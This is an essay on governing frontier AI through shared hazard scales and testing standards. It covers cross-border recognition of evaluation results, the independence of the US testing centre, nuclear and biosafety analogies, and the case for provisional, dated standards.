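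The timing was partly diplomatic. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) reports that the plan followed talks between the United States and China and came just before the company's chief executive was to speak at the United Nations. China already has its own scheme for grading risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, 2026), published the same month, has an appendix of grading principles and a new appendix on managing the risks of agents. Officials behind both schemes would have to accept an international measurement, and American leadership could make that harder.

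Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a more detailed division of labour. Governments would set safety standards and require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers would still test their own models, and qualified third parties would check them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grew. Governments would build on industry's existing practices but keep the final say over requirements. They would also get legal powers in advance to respond to new dangers, first by demanding information and tests and then, if necessary, by limiting computing power.

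The paper is also the most specific about comparing results across borders. It proposes that governments agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and that they run joint exercises. They could then accept one another's assessments where "requirements and methods are equivalent". Microsoft also wants compatible taxonomies for serious incidents and a common set of facts in every incident report.

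This would let countries keep different rules. Suppose Britain and Japan both accept a test in which a model gets ten attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks, and a model solves 90 of them, or 45 per cent. Both could use that result even if Britain required stronger safeguards at 40 per cent and Japan at 50. But if Japan's law required 30 attempts at each task, Japan could not use the result unless the testers had kept data from the extra attempts. Much of the difficulty is therefore in defining "equivalent", which somebody would have to do for each kind of test.

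*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. It puts the need to define harms and acceptable risks first, ahead of the lack of a legal power to access models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. This order is sensible because a testing institute can measure how often a model succeeds but has no special authority to decide how many successes the public should tolerate.

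### The independence of the American testing centre

CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST, is an obvious candidate to maintain an American hazard scale. In June 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed making it the federal government's main institution for frontier safety. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi strongly agrees that the centre should have this responsibility and that power should not be concentrated in the National Security Agency.

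The centre's position has since become less certain, because the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. There they could have more influence and respond faster in an emergency, but they would also be closer to people with political reasons to want a particular result. A president who had promised faster AI development might not welcome a finding that a popular American model belonged at the highest hazard level, while a president who disliked a company might be too eager for such a finding about its model.

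The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangerous abilities and also promotes American interests abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

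Foreign governments also have to trust the centre to accept its results. A European regulator might reasonably hesitate to rely on a low hazard level for an American model if the officials who assigned it answered to the White House. The centre could reduce this doubt by publishing its methods and letting another institute repeat part of each assessment.

Examiners also need independence from the companies they examine. The embedded teams proposed in the policy paper would see decisions as developers made them, a large advantage over a review after an accident. But people who spend years in one office can come to share the outlook of those who work there. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors stays at a power plant.

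### The case against standardising now

The main objection to all these plans is that officials would fix a standard before scientists knew what to measure. For example, if a law had defined a dangerous model by its score on one of the 2024 exams of dangerous knowledge, nearly every leading model would soon have qualified, and the law would no longer have distinguished between them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a related point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It treats them as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

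Companies could also design their products to stay below the thresholds in a fixed standard. Nuclear rules let an operator divide a site into segments if an accident in one could not involve material in another, and each segment can then fall into a lower hazard category. An AI developer might split a dangerous ability between two models so that neither reached a threshold alone, even though a user could switch between them in seconds. An assessor would need to test the models together to detect the combined ability.

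How serious the objection is depends on what the standard covers. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management into those where experts lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but carry it out badly.

Poor reporting is a reason to standardise sooner. Few people dispute that a company should report how many questions it asked, which safeguards were active and how uncertain the score was, yet even detailed company reports have left out details like these. A rule requiring them would not need a new scientific theory and would do little harm if researchers later found a better test.

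AI developers use capability thresholds, while older industries limit harm. A common standard could combine the two, as the nuclear categories do. Operators measure grams of material, but the limits on grams come from an estimate of dose. An agency could likewise set a limit on capability and publish the estimate of harm behind it. For example, if it assumed ten attempted attacks a year and tolerated one additional success every 20 years, a model could add at most 0.5 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success.

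That figure would be easy to criticise and revise, but nearly impossible to test. If 10 per cent of people succeed at a stand-in task without AI, a trial would need roughly 28,000 people in each group for an increase of 0.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. How strict the limit is, and so whether a trial can check it, depends on the number of attempted attacks a year, which is unknown. If the agency assumed one instead of ten, the limit would be 5 points, and about 300 people in each group would be enough.

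The objection is strongest where experts lack consensus. Nobody yet knows how well success at a harmless laboratory task predicts success at a dangerous one, so a committee that adopted a permanent uplift threshold in 2026 would mostly be guessing.

### Provisional standards with dates

Supporters of early standards reply that governments and companies are already making decisions with whatever measures they have. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues for "consensus safeguards today", followed by stronger rules as people learn from experience. Waiting for settled science would leave each developer using its own levels, which rest on the same unsettled science.

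The older systems support this reply, because all of them began with imperfect rules and changed. The American biosafety manual has had six editions since 1984. CVSS is on its fourth major version, and careful analysts give the version number with each score. Later guidance even raised the Category 3 limit for plutonium from 8.4 to 38.6 grams, after scientists revised their estimates of the dose a gram could cause. A building with 20 grams could therefore have dropped out of Category 3 while holding the same amount of plutonium.

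Provisional rules can go unrevised, though. The EU, for example, has never changed its "initial" limit of 10^25 operations. China's framework has had a new edition every year since 2024, so faster revision is possible, although voluntary guidance is easier to rewrite than law. A hazard scale could have an expiry date, so that officials would have to renew or replace it.

Revision would also be much easier if assessors kept the data behind each level. Suppose a 2026 edition puts a model at Level 3 if it raises novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. In a trial, 40 of 200 people succeed without the model and 76 of 200 with it, an increase of 18 points, so the model is at Level 2. If the 2027 edition lowers the threshold to 15 points, anyone with the original counts can immediately move the model to Level 3. If the company published only "Level 2", someone would have to run the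 trial again.

Agencies could finish some of this work in six months. President Trump's June 2026 order gave them about two months to produce a classified cyber benchmark, and testers can run many hacking tests without recruiting volunteers. Agencies could also agree in that time on definitions, a reporting format and a rule for uncertain results. An uplift threshold for biological weapons would take longer to justify, because a single laboratory trial can take more than six months to run and publish. The first edition of a hazard scale could still include a biological level if that level were marked as a judgement and given a review date.
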